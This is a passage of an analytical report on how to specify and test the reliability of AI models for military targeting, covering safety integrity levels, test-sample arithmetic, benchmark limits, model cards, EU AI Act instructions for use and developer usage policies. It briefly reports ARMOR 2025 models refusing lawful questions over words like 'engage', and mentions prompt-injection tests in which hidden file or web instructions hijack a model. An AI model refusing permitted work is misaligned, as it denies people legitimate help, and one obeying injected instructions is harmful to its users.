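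Factories, railways and carmakers use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It grades each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. According to Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a function that acts only rarely, such as an emergency shutdown, must fail on fewer than one in 10 demands at SIL 1 and fewer than one in 10,000 at SIL 4, with each level ten times stricter than the one before. For functions in frequent or constant use, the limit falls from 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 1 to 10⁻⁸ at SIL 4.

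The required reliability level depends on how much risk the function has to remove. If a chemical plant would overheat once in ten years and its owners can tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years, the shutdown system may fail on one demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. By the same reasoning, a vehicle classifier could have a mild target if it sorted images for an analyst, but would need a far stricter one if its output launched a missile.

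### Can a model have a failure rate?

Valves and circuits wear out more or less at random, so their makers can measure how often they fail. Software, which does not wear out, fails whenever an input reaches a mistake in the program, and it will fail again on the same input. Engineers call such failures systematic.

For this reason, aviation standards set no failure rate for software, but require stricter development and checking where a failure would do more harm (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). The numbers in IEC 61508 do not apply directly to software either, because they cover random failures of whole safety functions, which always include some hardware (Ladkin, 2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*).

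Khlaaf concludes that measuring the safety of software through random failures is technically infeasible and distracts from the design faults that cause the trouble, and that the same holds for AI models. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, agrees that a trained network's errors are systematic, but he derives a rate from how often the troublesome inputs turn up:

P(failure) = Σₓ *e*(*x*) · P(*x*)

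Here P(*x*) is the probability that input *x* occurs, and *e*(*x*) is 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 otherwise. Suppose a classifier fails on every image taken at dusk and on no others. If 2% of a unit's images are taken at dusk, the failure rate is 2%. If the unit starts flying only at dusk, the rate becomes 100%, even though the model is unchanged.

Pai's definition is sound, but it makes the failure rate a property of the model and its surroundings together.

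Khlaaf's stronger point is that engineers gain confidence in ordinary software by analysing the code and proving that it has certain properties, but these methods do not carry over to a trained network. Confidence in an AI model therefore has to depend more on measurement.

### From a target for the aircraft to a target for the model

Pai works through the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network classifies each camera image as containing the sign or not. Separate software then confirms a sign if at least six of twelve consecutive results are positive.

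The safety assessment rates a missing or faulty warning as minor, so the limit for the whole warning function is 10⁻³ per flight hour. This rating depends on the pilots, who are supposed to watch for signs themselves. If nobody were watching and a missed sign could destroy the aircraft, the limit would be a million times stricter.

Engineers then use a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a larger one, to divide the limit among the parts that could cause the failure. The sign detector's share is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Since an aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

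The next step is to find how often the network may miss the sign in a single image. Call that miss rate *p*. The system overlooks a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the twelve images. If each image is an independent trial, the chance of this is

P(sign overlooked) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of twelve. At *p* = 0.124 the result is almost exactly one in 5,000. Pai takes 0.1 to leave some margin, which lowers it to about one in 20,000. A network that is wrong on a tenth of its images can thus serve in a system that overlooks very few signs. The margin disappears quickly, though. At *p* = 0.2 the system overlooks one sign in 256.

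How many images the network can be allowed to miss depends on the confirmation rule. If five positive reports were enough, the network could miss about 17% of images, but if seven were required, it could miss only 8% to 9%. Requiring fewer reports also lets through more false warnings. Pai leaves these out of the calculation and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

To check the miss rate, testers need enough images to tell 0.1 from 0.124. Pai uses a standard bound on the number of samples,

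*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the error that testers can tolerate in their estimate and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε at 0.012, half the gap between the two rates, and δ at 0.001, they need 26,393 independent images. Pai describes this as a pessimistic figure, because the bound holds for any distribution of data.

The weak point is the assumption that the twelve images are independent. At 30 knots, the pilot's reaction and braking leave the system only about 1.2 seconds to confirm the sign, and all twelve images come from that interval. If fog or glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the rest.

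Suppose fog hides the sign throughout 1% of approaches, and the network misses 9% of images during the other approaches. Its average miss rate is just under 10%, so it meets the requirement for single images. Yet the system overlooks at least one sign in 100, fifty times the target.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, but says the formula serves only to set the requirements, not to verify them. That is a fair defence of the method, but testers must then also run the system on whole approaches and count the signs it overlooks, because passing the image test is not enough.

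### How much testing a threshold needs

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of independent trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

A tester who wants 95% confidence needs a test so long that a system with a failure rate right at the threshold would have only a 5% chance of a clean run. Setting e^(−*np*) to 0.05 gives *np* = ln 20, or about 3, so

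*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

By the same formula, a system that completes *n* trials without failing has a failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. It therefore takes 3,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below one in 1,000, and 15,000 approaches without a miss to show that Pai's system overlooks fewer than one sign in 5,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. Ladkin applies these formulas to the integrity levels, and the last row of the table below extends them to the aviation target.

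| Target | Clean demands needed (95%) | Clean hours needed (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| Catastrophic failure in aviation | Not applicable | 3 billion |

These are the figures for a perfect run. A tester who plans to allow one failure needs about 4.7/*p* trials instead of 3/*p*.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They also examined whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, finding the last bug that had to be removed would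 take about 340,000 years.

Speeding up the tests helps when a system receives few inputs in normal use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month could be tested in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They ruled this out for the flight controls they were studying, which handle ten or more inputs every second. But it suits a headquarters tool that answers a few questions a day. Testers can put thousands of questions to it overnight, though marking the answers takes longer.

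Aircraft makers reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour mostly by combining parts. If two channels fail independently, each at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, the probability that both fail in the same hour is about 10⁻⁹. A maker can show the rate for one channel with about 100,000 failure-free hours. The combined figure holds only if the channels fail independently, which Butler and Finelli argue no experiment can establish at such low rates. The FAA asks makers to look for common causes of failure, such as a shared design error or a fire that reaches both channels.

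An AI model can benefit from this arithmetic when it is paired with a different kind of safeguard, such as a geofence that limits where a drone may attack, but two similar neural networks will benefit much less.

### How AI models break the assumptions

*Independence.* *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that detectors with the same training data, architecture and learning procedure may make correlated errors when conditions change. If three such detectors vote on each target, they may all be wrong at once. Similarly, drones that run the same model are likely to make the same mistake on similar images, such as taking a tractor for a gun, whereas if one human pilot makes that mistake, other pilots may still get it right.

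*Representative conditions.* Ladkin strictly requires the test inputs to have the same distribution as the inputs in use. In one case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. No amount of testing without jamming would have revealed this dependence.

Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but they don't by themselves show that a model meets its reliability threshold in real use. Given Bougacha and colleagues' results with X-Plane images, a million simulated landings without a failure should count mainly as evidence of how the model performs in the simulator.

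A test run without failures is evidence only about the version tested. Retraining can change a network's response to any input, including those it used to get right, so the failure-free count should restart after each update unless the developer can justify carrying some of it over. This is a serious problem in a war, where developers may need to update a target recogniser whenever the enemy changes its camouflage. Longer testing delays the update, so a force has to choose how much old evidence it will accept for a new version.

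Ladkin also requires that testers observe and record every failure. They can do this on a test range, where they know the location of every target. In the field, nobody sees most of the targets that a detector misses, so the deployer's own logs will make the system look more reliable than it is.

Testing is still useful. The 3/*n* rule gives the minimum evidence that could support a threshold, and each assumption that does not hold increases the amount needed.

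### When real targets are rare

Interpreting a detector's accuracy also requires knowing how common targets will be. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of non-targets that the detector correctly leaves unflagged. If a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity processes 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets, it will flag 9.9 of the targets on average. It will also flag an average of 1% of the 990 other objects, which is another 9.9, so about half of its alarms will be false.

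| Real targets among 1,000 objects | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 91% |

Test sets often contain many targets, because a set with few targets gives little information about how often the detector misses them. A supplier who tests on equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles can truthfully report that 99% of alarms are correct, but most alarms will be wrong when a crew uses the detector to search a province with few tanks. For 90% of alarms to be correct when one object in 100 is a target, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

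The consequences of a false alarm depend on who or what acts on it. Ten false alarms take up a few minutes if an analyst checks every alarm, but they lead to ten attacks on the wrong objects if the detector controls a weapon and nobody checks.

### Measured performance on military tasks

Researchers have published some error rates for military tasks, though the scarcity of public data limits them. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, tested eight ready-made detectors on a new set of images of military vehicles, some of them small or partly hidden. It scored them by mean average precision, which combines performance over many alarm settings. This score is useful for choosing between detectors, but it is not directly comparable with a reliability threshold because it does not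 give the false alarm rate at the one setting a crew would use.

Radar recognition has a much longer record. Researchers have used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, for more than 25 years, and neural networks now score about 99% under its standard conditions. But *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) recounts repeated evidence that a network can achieve much of this accuracy using the ground in the images. The vehicles stood in a single grass field, and the pattern of echoes around each one differs enough to identify it. Networks trained only on the background do better than chance.

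A 99% score on MSTAR is weak evidence that a network would recognise the same vehicle on a road. Testers can easily check whether the network relies on the background by hiding the vehicle and scoring the network on the rest of the image, as Shaya does with a newer dataset.

*Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (2026) tested a small network that distinguishes three MSTAR vehicles: a tank, an infantry fighting vehicle and an armoured personnel carrier. The network classified 89.3% of 300 uncompressed images correctly. After heavy compression with a video format, its accuracy fell to 48.0%, compared with about 33% for guessing, although the vehicles, radar and network had not changed. An integrator who compressed images to fit a narrow radio link could therefore lose most of the network's measured advantage over guessing, so a reliability threshold should specify the compression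 as well as the range and weather.

Most published tests of language models are examinations. The most detailed is *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Virginia Tech with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. The team took rules from US texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and used three families of language models to turn them into multiple-choice questions with three options each. People then checked that the source text supported the answer marked correct. This left 519 questions in 12 categories, such as proportionality, treatment of detainees and accurate reporting.

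Johns and colleagues report testing 21 models but list average scores for 20. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4%, and Mistral 7B lowest, at 81.1%. GPT-5 Mini scored 94.3% and Claude 4.5 Haiku 93.1%. Models scored lower on questions about detainees and moral reasoning than on questions about clear-cut rules. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, and words such as "engage" appeared to trigger some refusals, even though the questions were about lawful conduct. Most of these models are small or old, so the results are weak evidence of how the best models at the end of 2026 would perform.

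A score of 95.4% means about 24 wrong answers, and its margin of error, roughly two percentage points either way, is too wide to distinguish between the top half-dozen models. Even a perfect score would only show, by the 3/*n* rule, that the error rate is below about one in 170. That bound would apply to questions like these and not to decisions in the field, because the questions were not a random sample of real decisions.

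The average also gives every mistake the same weight, even though one question is about an attack expected to kill 15 civilians and another is about how quickly an ethics official must reply to a query on a general's financial disclosure form. An engineer who sets thresholds by severity would not average these together. A fairer test of fitness for military use would report errors separately by the harm they could cause, and would probably allow very few in the worst class.

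The question about civilian deaths has three options. One wrong option forbids any attack that harms civilians, and the other permits all such attacks. A model can pick the right answer if it knows the usual wording of the proportionality rule, but an officer has to estimate the deaths and the military gain from poor information, without a list of options to choose from.

Johns and colleagues accept much of this. They treat a strong result as "competence on structured constrained judgments, not as readiness for autonomous use", since the test leaves out long plans, uncertain sensors, deception and broken communications. Yet they also propose that officials use the benchmark as a procurement gate to confirm that a model has the restraint that lawful conduct requires. Given their caveat, a low score is a good reason to reject a model, but officials would need further evidence before buying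 one that scores well.

Other tests come closer to practice in some respects. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945. Open-source models reasoned much worse when the terrain was complex or the two sides were very unequal. *WARBENCH* also warns that a model that scores well on a cloud server may fail on the smaller hardware that troops carry. *SALUTE* (2026) tested models on military doctrine and news, using both multiple-choice and open questions. A model adapted by training on military text beat the general model it came from on all eight tasks. This is good evidence that such training improves answers about military text, but not that it improves performance in operations.

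### Making "not reliable enough" a claim that people can test

Anthropic's main reason for keeping its models out of fully autonomous weapons is that the models are not reliable enough. As worded, this claim can't be tested because it includes no task, error or number.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Find and attack self-propelled artillery in a marked area by day, with no human decision |
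| Error that counts | An attack on anything else, with missed artillery recorded separately |
| Exposure | About 1,000 objects seen per flight, 10 of them artillery |
| Number | At most one wrongful attack in 100 flights |
| Comparison | Trained drone crews with the same footage and the same time to decide |

With 99% specificity, this drone would make about ten wrongful attacks per flight. To stay within the limit of one wrongful attack per 100 flights, it could make at most one such error per 99,000 objects that are not targets, which is a specificity of about 99.999%. Under the 3/*n* rule, 300 flights without a wrongful attack would be enough to show that the drone meets this limit. An armed force could manage that many, because the drones can fly unarmed and record each decision to attack. A limit of one in 10,000 flights would require 30,000 test flights, which few armed forces could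 manage.

The flights would have to differ in terrain, season, vehicles and camouflage, because the results of 300 flights over the same 20 vehicles on one range would be far from independent.

Comparison with human crews matters because people also attack the wrong things, and a machine that does so less often could save lives. The comparison requires more data because testers have to measure both error rates. If crews attack wrongly in 1% of cases and the machine in 0.5%, testers would need about 4,700 cases for each to detect the difference reliably, by a standard calculation. Showing the same cases to both would reduce this number. Average error rates should not be the only comparison, because a crew that makes an error can notice it and stop, whereas a fleet with a shared model may repeat it until somebody intervenes.

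Pai's formula is harder to apply against an enemy, because it needs a probability for each input, and an opponent who learns what fools the model will supply that input as often as possible. Trials can include teams who try to deceive the drone with decoys, nets or smoke. The resulting failure rate applies only to the tricks those teams thought of, and it has to have an expiry date.

Judged against a specification like this one, the claim that nobody has shown these models to be reliable enough is well supported by the published evidence. Anthropic's stronger claim, that the models are too unreliable, may also be true, but it needs a test of the models on the task. Examinations such as *ARMOR 2025* do not test target selection, and the radar and drone studies mostly concern small dedicated networks, so they neither confirm nor refute a claim about large general-purpose models. The radar and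 drone studies do show how far a good score can fall when the background, the light or the compression changes.

The narrower claim may be enough for a decision about use. In aviation, the company seeking approval has to show that its design is safe, without the regulator having to prove it dangerous. If armed forces and their suppliers adopt the same rule for autonomous weapons, they still have to agree on the task, what counts as an error and the reliability threshold before testing begins. Otherwise the supplier can reject any result as insufficient, and the customer can accept any result as good enough.

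## Documents that tell the deployer the limits

A crew can respect an operating limit only if somebody writes it down where the crew, or the officers who draft its orders, will read it. For AI, three kinds of document convey most of these limits, and only one of them, the instructions for use, can impose obligations on the deployer.

| Document | Who writes it | Who mainly reads it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
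| Model card | The model's developer | Engineers who choose a model or build on it | Information only |
| System card | The laboratory that trained a leading model | Customers, safety researchers, regulators | Information only |
| Instructions for use | The company that sells a regulated product | The deployer | EU law will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow them |

### Model cards and system cards

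A model card is a short description that a developer publishes with a model. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, and it later became standard on Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the cards mostly report performance, while the sections on risks and limitations are optional and often lack detail.

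Google still uses the format. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as a source of "essential information" on the company's models, including their known limitations. Those limitations can be hard to find. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots interpret their surroundings. Its entry on known limitations refers the reader to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, which covers a general-purpose model and whose own entry refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. Cross-references avoid repetition, but a robot builder who wants to know when the model misjudges a distance is unlikely to find the answer in a card for an older chatbot model.

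A system card is a much longer report that a laboratory issues with a leading model. It covers tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse and the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes one model in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The "system" is the model plus the laboratory's safeguards, not the product a customer builds, so no system card can describe that product's camera, radio link or crew.

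Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. Chae and colleagues note that models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes most open-weight models.

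### What open-weight model cards leave out

A model card matters most for an open-weight model, because the deployer may have no other contact with the developer. Chae and colleagues, most of them at Seoul National University, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

| What came with the model | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
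| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Fields specifically about safety | 376 | 75.2% |
| A usage policy | 106 | 21.2% |

They also searched the cards for keywords from a US government list of AI risks. Keywords for information security appeared for 288 models, those for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for 256, and those for bias for 183. These counts probably overstate how many cards discuss the risks. The weapons keywords include every word that starts with "capabilit", and the security keywords include "capabilities" and "availability", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would count under both headings.

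Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones, so a deployer cannot assume that a widely used model comes with a thorough card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts, but the counts differed considerably between developers. Meta's and Google's cards contained many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

Chae and colleagues' more useful criticisms are about the content of the cards. Many contain warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without describing a test, a failure or the conditions that cause it, so the deployer has nothing to check. Many also do not disclose that a model was trained on other models' outputs. That omission can hide a shared source of error, such as labels produced by the same older model, from a military integrator who wants several detectors to vote on a target.

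As a remedy, Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that works together with a usage policy and a licence written for AI models. The developer would list:

- intended and discouraged uses, and the tools the model can reach
- the models it came from or learned from
- who or what supplied the feedback that shaped its behaviour
- how it responded to harmful requests, with the size and date of the test and who judged the answers
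- known failures, and what nobody has tested

The safety card applies to one release only. Anyone who retrains the model is supposed to test it again and update the card.

This would be a clear improvement, especially the line for what nobody has tested. But the template is mainly about misuse, with checklists that cover attempts to get round safeguards, medical and legal advice, self-harm and child safety. Benchmark scores are optional, and the template has no set place for distance, light or the error rate on a task, so a drone's integrator would learn where the recogniser came from but not how far away it can recognise a truck.

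Developers would also be reporting on themselves. Chae and colleagues accept that developers have reasons to be selective, and suggest outside audits and checks by the platforms that host models. Research on consumer law has also found that compulsory disclosures often fail to inform the people they are meant for. The reply is that engineers read model cards and can use technical detail. That is partly right, but in an armed force the person who most needs to know the limit may be an officer who never visits Hugging Face to read one. Nobody has yet measured whether fuller cards reduce misuse.

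### What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act is stricter about products. The "provider", meaning the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, must supply instructions for use with every high-risk system. An integrator that builds a product on somebody else's model and sells it is normally the provider, so it has to write the instructions.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, sets out the minimum contents of the instructions. They must identify the provider and the system's intended purpose. They must give the accuracy that testing showed and that the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also describe foreseeable risks (including those from misuse), the human oversight, hardware and maintenance the system needs, and any changes the provider has planned.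 Where relevant, the provider adds specifications for the input data, performance for particular groups of people, and help with interpreting the output and the logs.

If a supplier had sold TNO's vehicle classifier under these rules, it would have had to disclose both the classifier's average accuracy of 71% and, as far as it knew or could foresee this, that accuracy depended on the quality of the footage.

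The European Commission's *Article 15* repeats that providers must declare accuracy and the measure they used, but unlike aviation's table of failure rates, it sets no minimum. Under the Act, accuracy must be "appropriate", and the Commission is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the definition of intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, and draws on sales material as well as the instructions. A provider that advertises night-time use in a brochure will therefore struggle to argue that the intended purpose excluded it.

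The European Commission's *Article 26* makes the instructions binding on deployers, who must use the system accordingly and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the purpose. If they have reason to think that following the instructions may still create a risk, they must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. They must normally keep the logs for at least six months.

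The deployer's duty is only as precise as the provider's text. An inspector can check whether a deployer complied with "use in daylight above 2,000 lux", but not with "use in suitable conditions". Providers have some reason to write narrow limits, because a deployer who breaks one takes on much of the blame, but narrow limits also make a product harder to sell.

### When the rules apply, and to whom

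None of these duties binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring
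- **2 August 2028** for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date may go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements, since a significant redesign would make all the new requirements apply.

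The European Union has also moved some products to other laws. Machinery will get equivalent requirements under its own regulation by August 2028. In civil aviation, the Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, so the maker of an airliner's runway detector would find its obligations in those rules. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit the application of parts of the Act, including Article 13, where existing law protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by August 2027.

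Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems in so far as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the seller or user is a ministry or a private company. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and public international law governs defence.

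The EU AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military purposes, so documents written for civilian users can still reach soldiers in some cases. If a company sells the same high-risk system to hospitals and to an army's medical corps, it must write instructions for the hospitals, and the army can read them. Article 26 would not oblige the army to follow them in military use. The Act requires no instructions for a targeting module that only armed forces buy.

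An armed force can still copy the Article 13 list into its contracts and refuse delivery until the supplier has filled it in. Outsiders might never see the completed list, because some terms of the Pentagon's AI contracts became public only through litigation.

### A medical device with a binding label

Medical regulation provides an example of a precise label for an AI system. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first such product to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image.

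The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, and only for images from one camera model, the Topcon NW400. The agency listed patients who should not rely on it, such as those with persistent blurred vision or a history of laser treatment in the eye. It also excluded pregnant patients, because the disease can advance quickly in pregnancy and the software does not check for rapid change. If the images are good enough, the software makes one of only two recommendations, referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

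The performance figures came from a study of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. IDx-DR correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it. If one patient in ten has the condition, a clinic that screens 1,000 people should expect about 87 correct referrals and 95 unnecessary ones. An unnecessary referral means an extra visit to a specialist, so a clinic can tolerate an error rate that would be alarming in a weapon.

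A company may not market medical software for a new purpose without going back to the FDA, but American doctors may generally use an authorised device outside its label if they judge that a patient needs it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring the deployer to follow the instructions for use.

When a developer retrains a model, the label written for the earlier version goes out of date. Since December 2022, US law has let medical device manufacturers deal with this through a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. The plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

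Suppose the maker of an eye-screening tool wants it to work with a second camera. The plan would specify how many images to collect from that camera, how to retrain the model, and the minimum sensitivity and specificity it must reach in a fresh test. The maker can release the new version without another application if it passes, but otherwise has to keep the old version or ask for a new review. The plan would not cover changing the tool to detect a different disease.

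The AI Act has a similar mechanism. Changes that the provider planned at the first assessment belong in the instructions for use, and they do not count as the "substantial modification" that would require a new assessment.

Armed forces could use the same idea when developers update target recognisers. The force and the supplier would agree on the test and the pass mark beforehand, when nobody is under pressure to get an update to the front. The plan would not shorten the testing, but it would stop people from lowering the pass mark to suit the version they already have.

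### A frontier system card beside the Article 13 list

The Claude models released in November 2026 are a useful comparison because Anthropic publishes a great deal about them. The table draws on Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and on the sections of the system card listed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026). The card describes a model rather than a high-risk product, so Article 13 does not apply to it and gaps in the table are not breaches of the law.

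| Article 13 item | Nearest equivalent for Fable and Mythos 5.2 | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anthropic | Stated |
| Intended purpose | Hard technical problems, in fields such as coding, finance and science | Stated, but very broad |
| Accuracy and what affects it | Capability tests, including a report by METR, a nonprofit evaluator | Test results |
| Robustness and cybersecurity | Tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a file or web page hijack the model | Test results |
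| Risks from foreseeable misuse | Evaluations of biological threats, cyberattacks and influence campaigns | Test results, backed by limits on access |
| Data | A summary of the model's training | Description |
| Planned changes | A separate card for each version | No advance plan in the format |
| Expected accuracy on the deployer's task | None possible until someone defines the task | Left to the integrator |
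| Human oversight, logs and upkeep of the product | Depend on the product | Left to the integrator |

The clearest operating limit is on who may use a model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is the same underlying model, but organisations have to apply to use it for beneficial work in those fields. Anthropic can enforce this limit itself, whether or not the customer reads the documents.

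Most of the rest is test results, which a deployer cannot use as limits without further work. A prompt injection test can show how often attackers succeeded under the tester's conditions, but somebody still has to choose the success rate at which a headquarters should stop connecting the model to outside email. The right choice depends on what the model can do once an attacker controls it.

The missing accuracy figure is more serious for a deployer, and Anthropic could not provide it just by writing a longer card. Article 13 requires providers to state the accuracy to expect when a system is used for its intended purpose, and "hard technical problems" is too broad a purpose to have a single figure.

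An integrator who built the patrol-report tool described earlier could write instructions that supply most of the missing information. They would list the tool's limits and its error rate for each field of the form, measured on the unit's own reports. They would also name the analyst who checks the results and give the location of the logs.

Those figures would hold for only one version of the model. Anthropic released version 5.2 ten weeks after it issued the card for 5.1, so the integrator needs either a contract that keeps the tested version available or a change plan like the FDA's.

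## Uses that developers prohibit in their policies and licences

An integrator can find a model's error rate on a task acceptable and still lack permission to use the model for that task. Developers of general-purpose models publish usage policies, which list what customers may not do. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can close the account of anyone who breaks the policy. Customers can run an open-weight model without an account, so the developer has to put its restrictions in the licence.

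### The parts of a usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is one of the most detailed developer policies. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. It starts with bans that apply to every customer, covering subjects that include weapons, surveillance, fraud and election interference. Anthropic adds that it does not exclude entire industries, so an arms manufacturer may use Claude to check its invoices but not to design a fuse.

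Anthropic permits other uses on conditions. If Claude recommends a medical treatment, a loan decision or the outcome of an asylum claim, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. Some decisions wholly in the affected person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, need no review. Under the previous revision of the policy, announced in *Usage Policy Update* (2025), these rules covered only consumer-facing products, but they now cover everyone who uses Claude for such recommendations.

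The conditions for machines are closer to an engineer's operating limits. If Claude steers a drone or vehicle near people without a human approving each action, a qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it. The machine must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude, whereas the "last-mile targeting" on many Ukrainian drones continues the attack when a connection is lost. Limits on speed, force or operating area must be built into the machine or a separate controller, so that a mistake by the model cannot override them.

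Most developers reserve the right to make exceptions. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the contract and the safeguards adequate. As of September 2025, its help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example and kept the bans on weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship and malicious cyber operations. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, allow case-by-case exceptions that cover only the approved partner, use and conditions.

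Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has the loosest wording. It allows Google to make exceptions where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm, but specifies no procedure or safeguards for doing so. Because of such exceptions, nobody can tell from a public policy what a particular defence ministry may do. The Pentagon, for example, has negotiated separate terms with several developers.

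Developers can also change their policies. OpenAI's changelog has 14 entries from February 2021 to October 2026, or about one every five months. The company announced the latest revision on 21 October and applied it 30 days later. That is short notice for an armed force that has trained staff to use a tool, so a military contract should fix the version of the policy as well as the version of the model.

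### What six companies rule out

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a family of models that anyone can download. xAI, which makes the Grok models, now publishes its policy under the name SpaceXSI, and the current version took effect on 14 August (SpaceXSI, 2026). The French developer Mistral AI has applied its current *Usage Policy* (2025) since 28 November 2025.

| Company and date | Weapons and war | Surveillance | Infrastructure |
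|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Bars making or operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement" | Bars tracking people without consent, including for "battlefield management" | Bars "destruction or disruption" |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Bars "weapons development, procurement, or use" | Bars "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces" | Bars automating high-stakes actions "without human review" |
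| Google, December 2024 | No weapons clause, but bars content that facilitates "violence" | Bars content that "monitors people without their consent" | Bars "disruption to Google's or others' infrastructure" |
| Meta, for Llama 4, 2025 | Bars "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" | Bars "espionage" | Bars impairing a "website or computer system" |
| SpaceXSI (xAI), August 2026 | Bars developing "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction" | Bars "espionage" and "stalking" | No specific clause, but bars hacking and destroying property |
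| Mistral AI, November 2025 | Bars content related to "weapons development, military and warfare" | Bars content that "violates the privacy of others" | Bars content related to "operation of critical infrastructure" |

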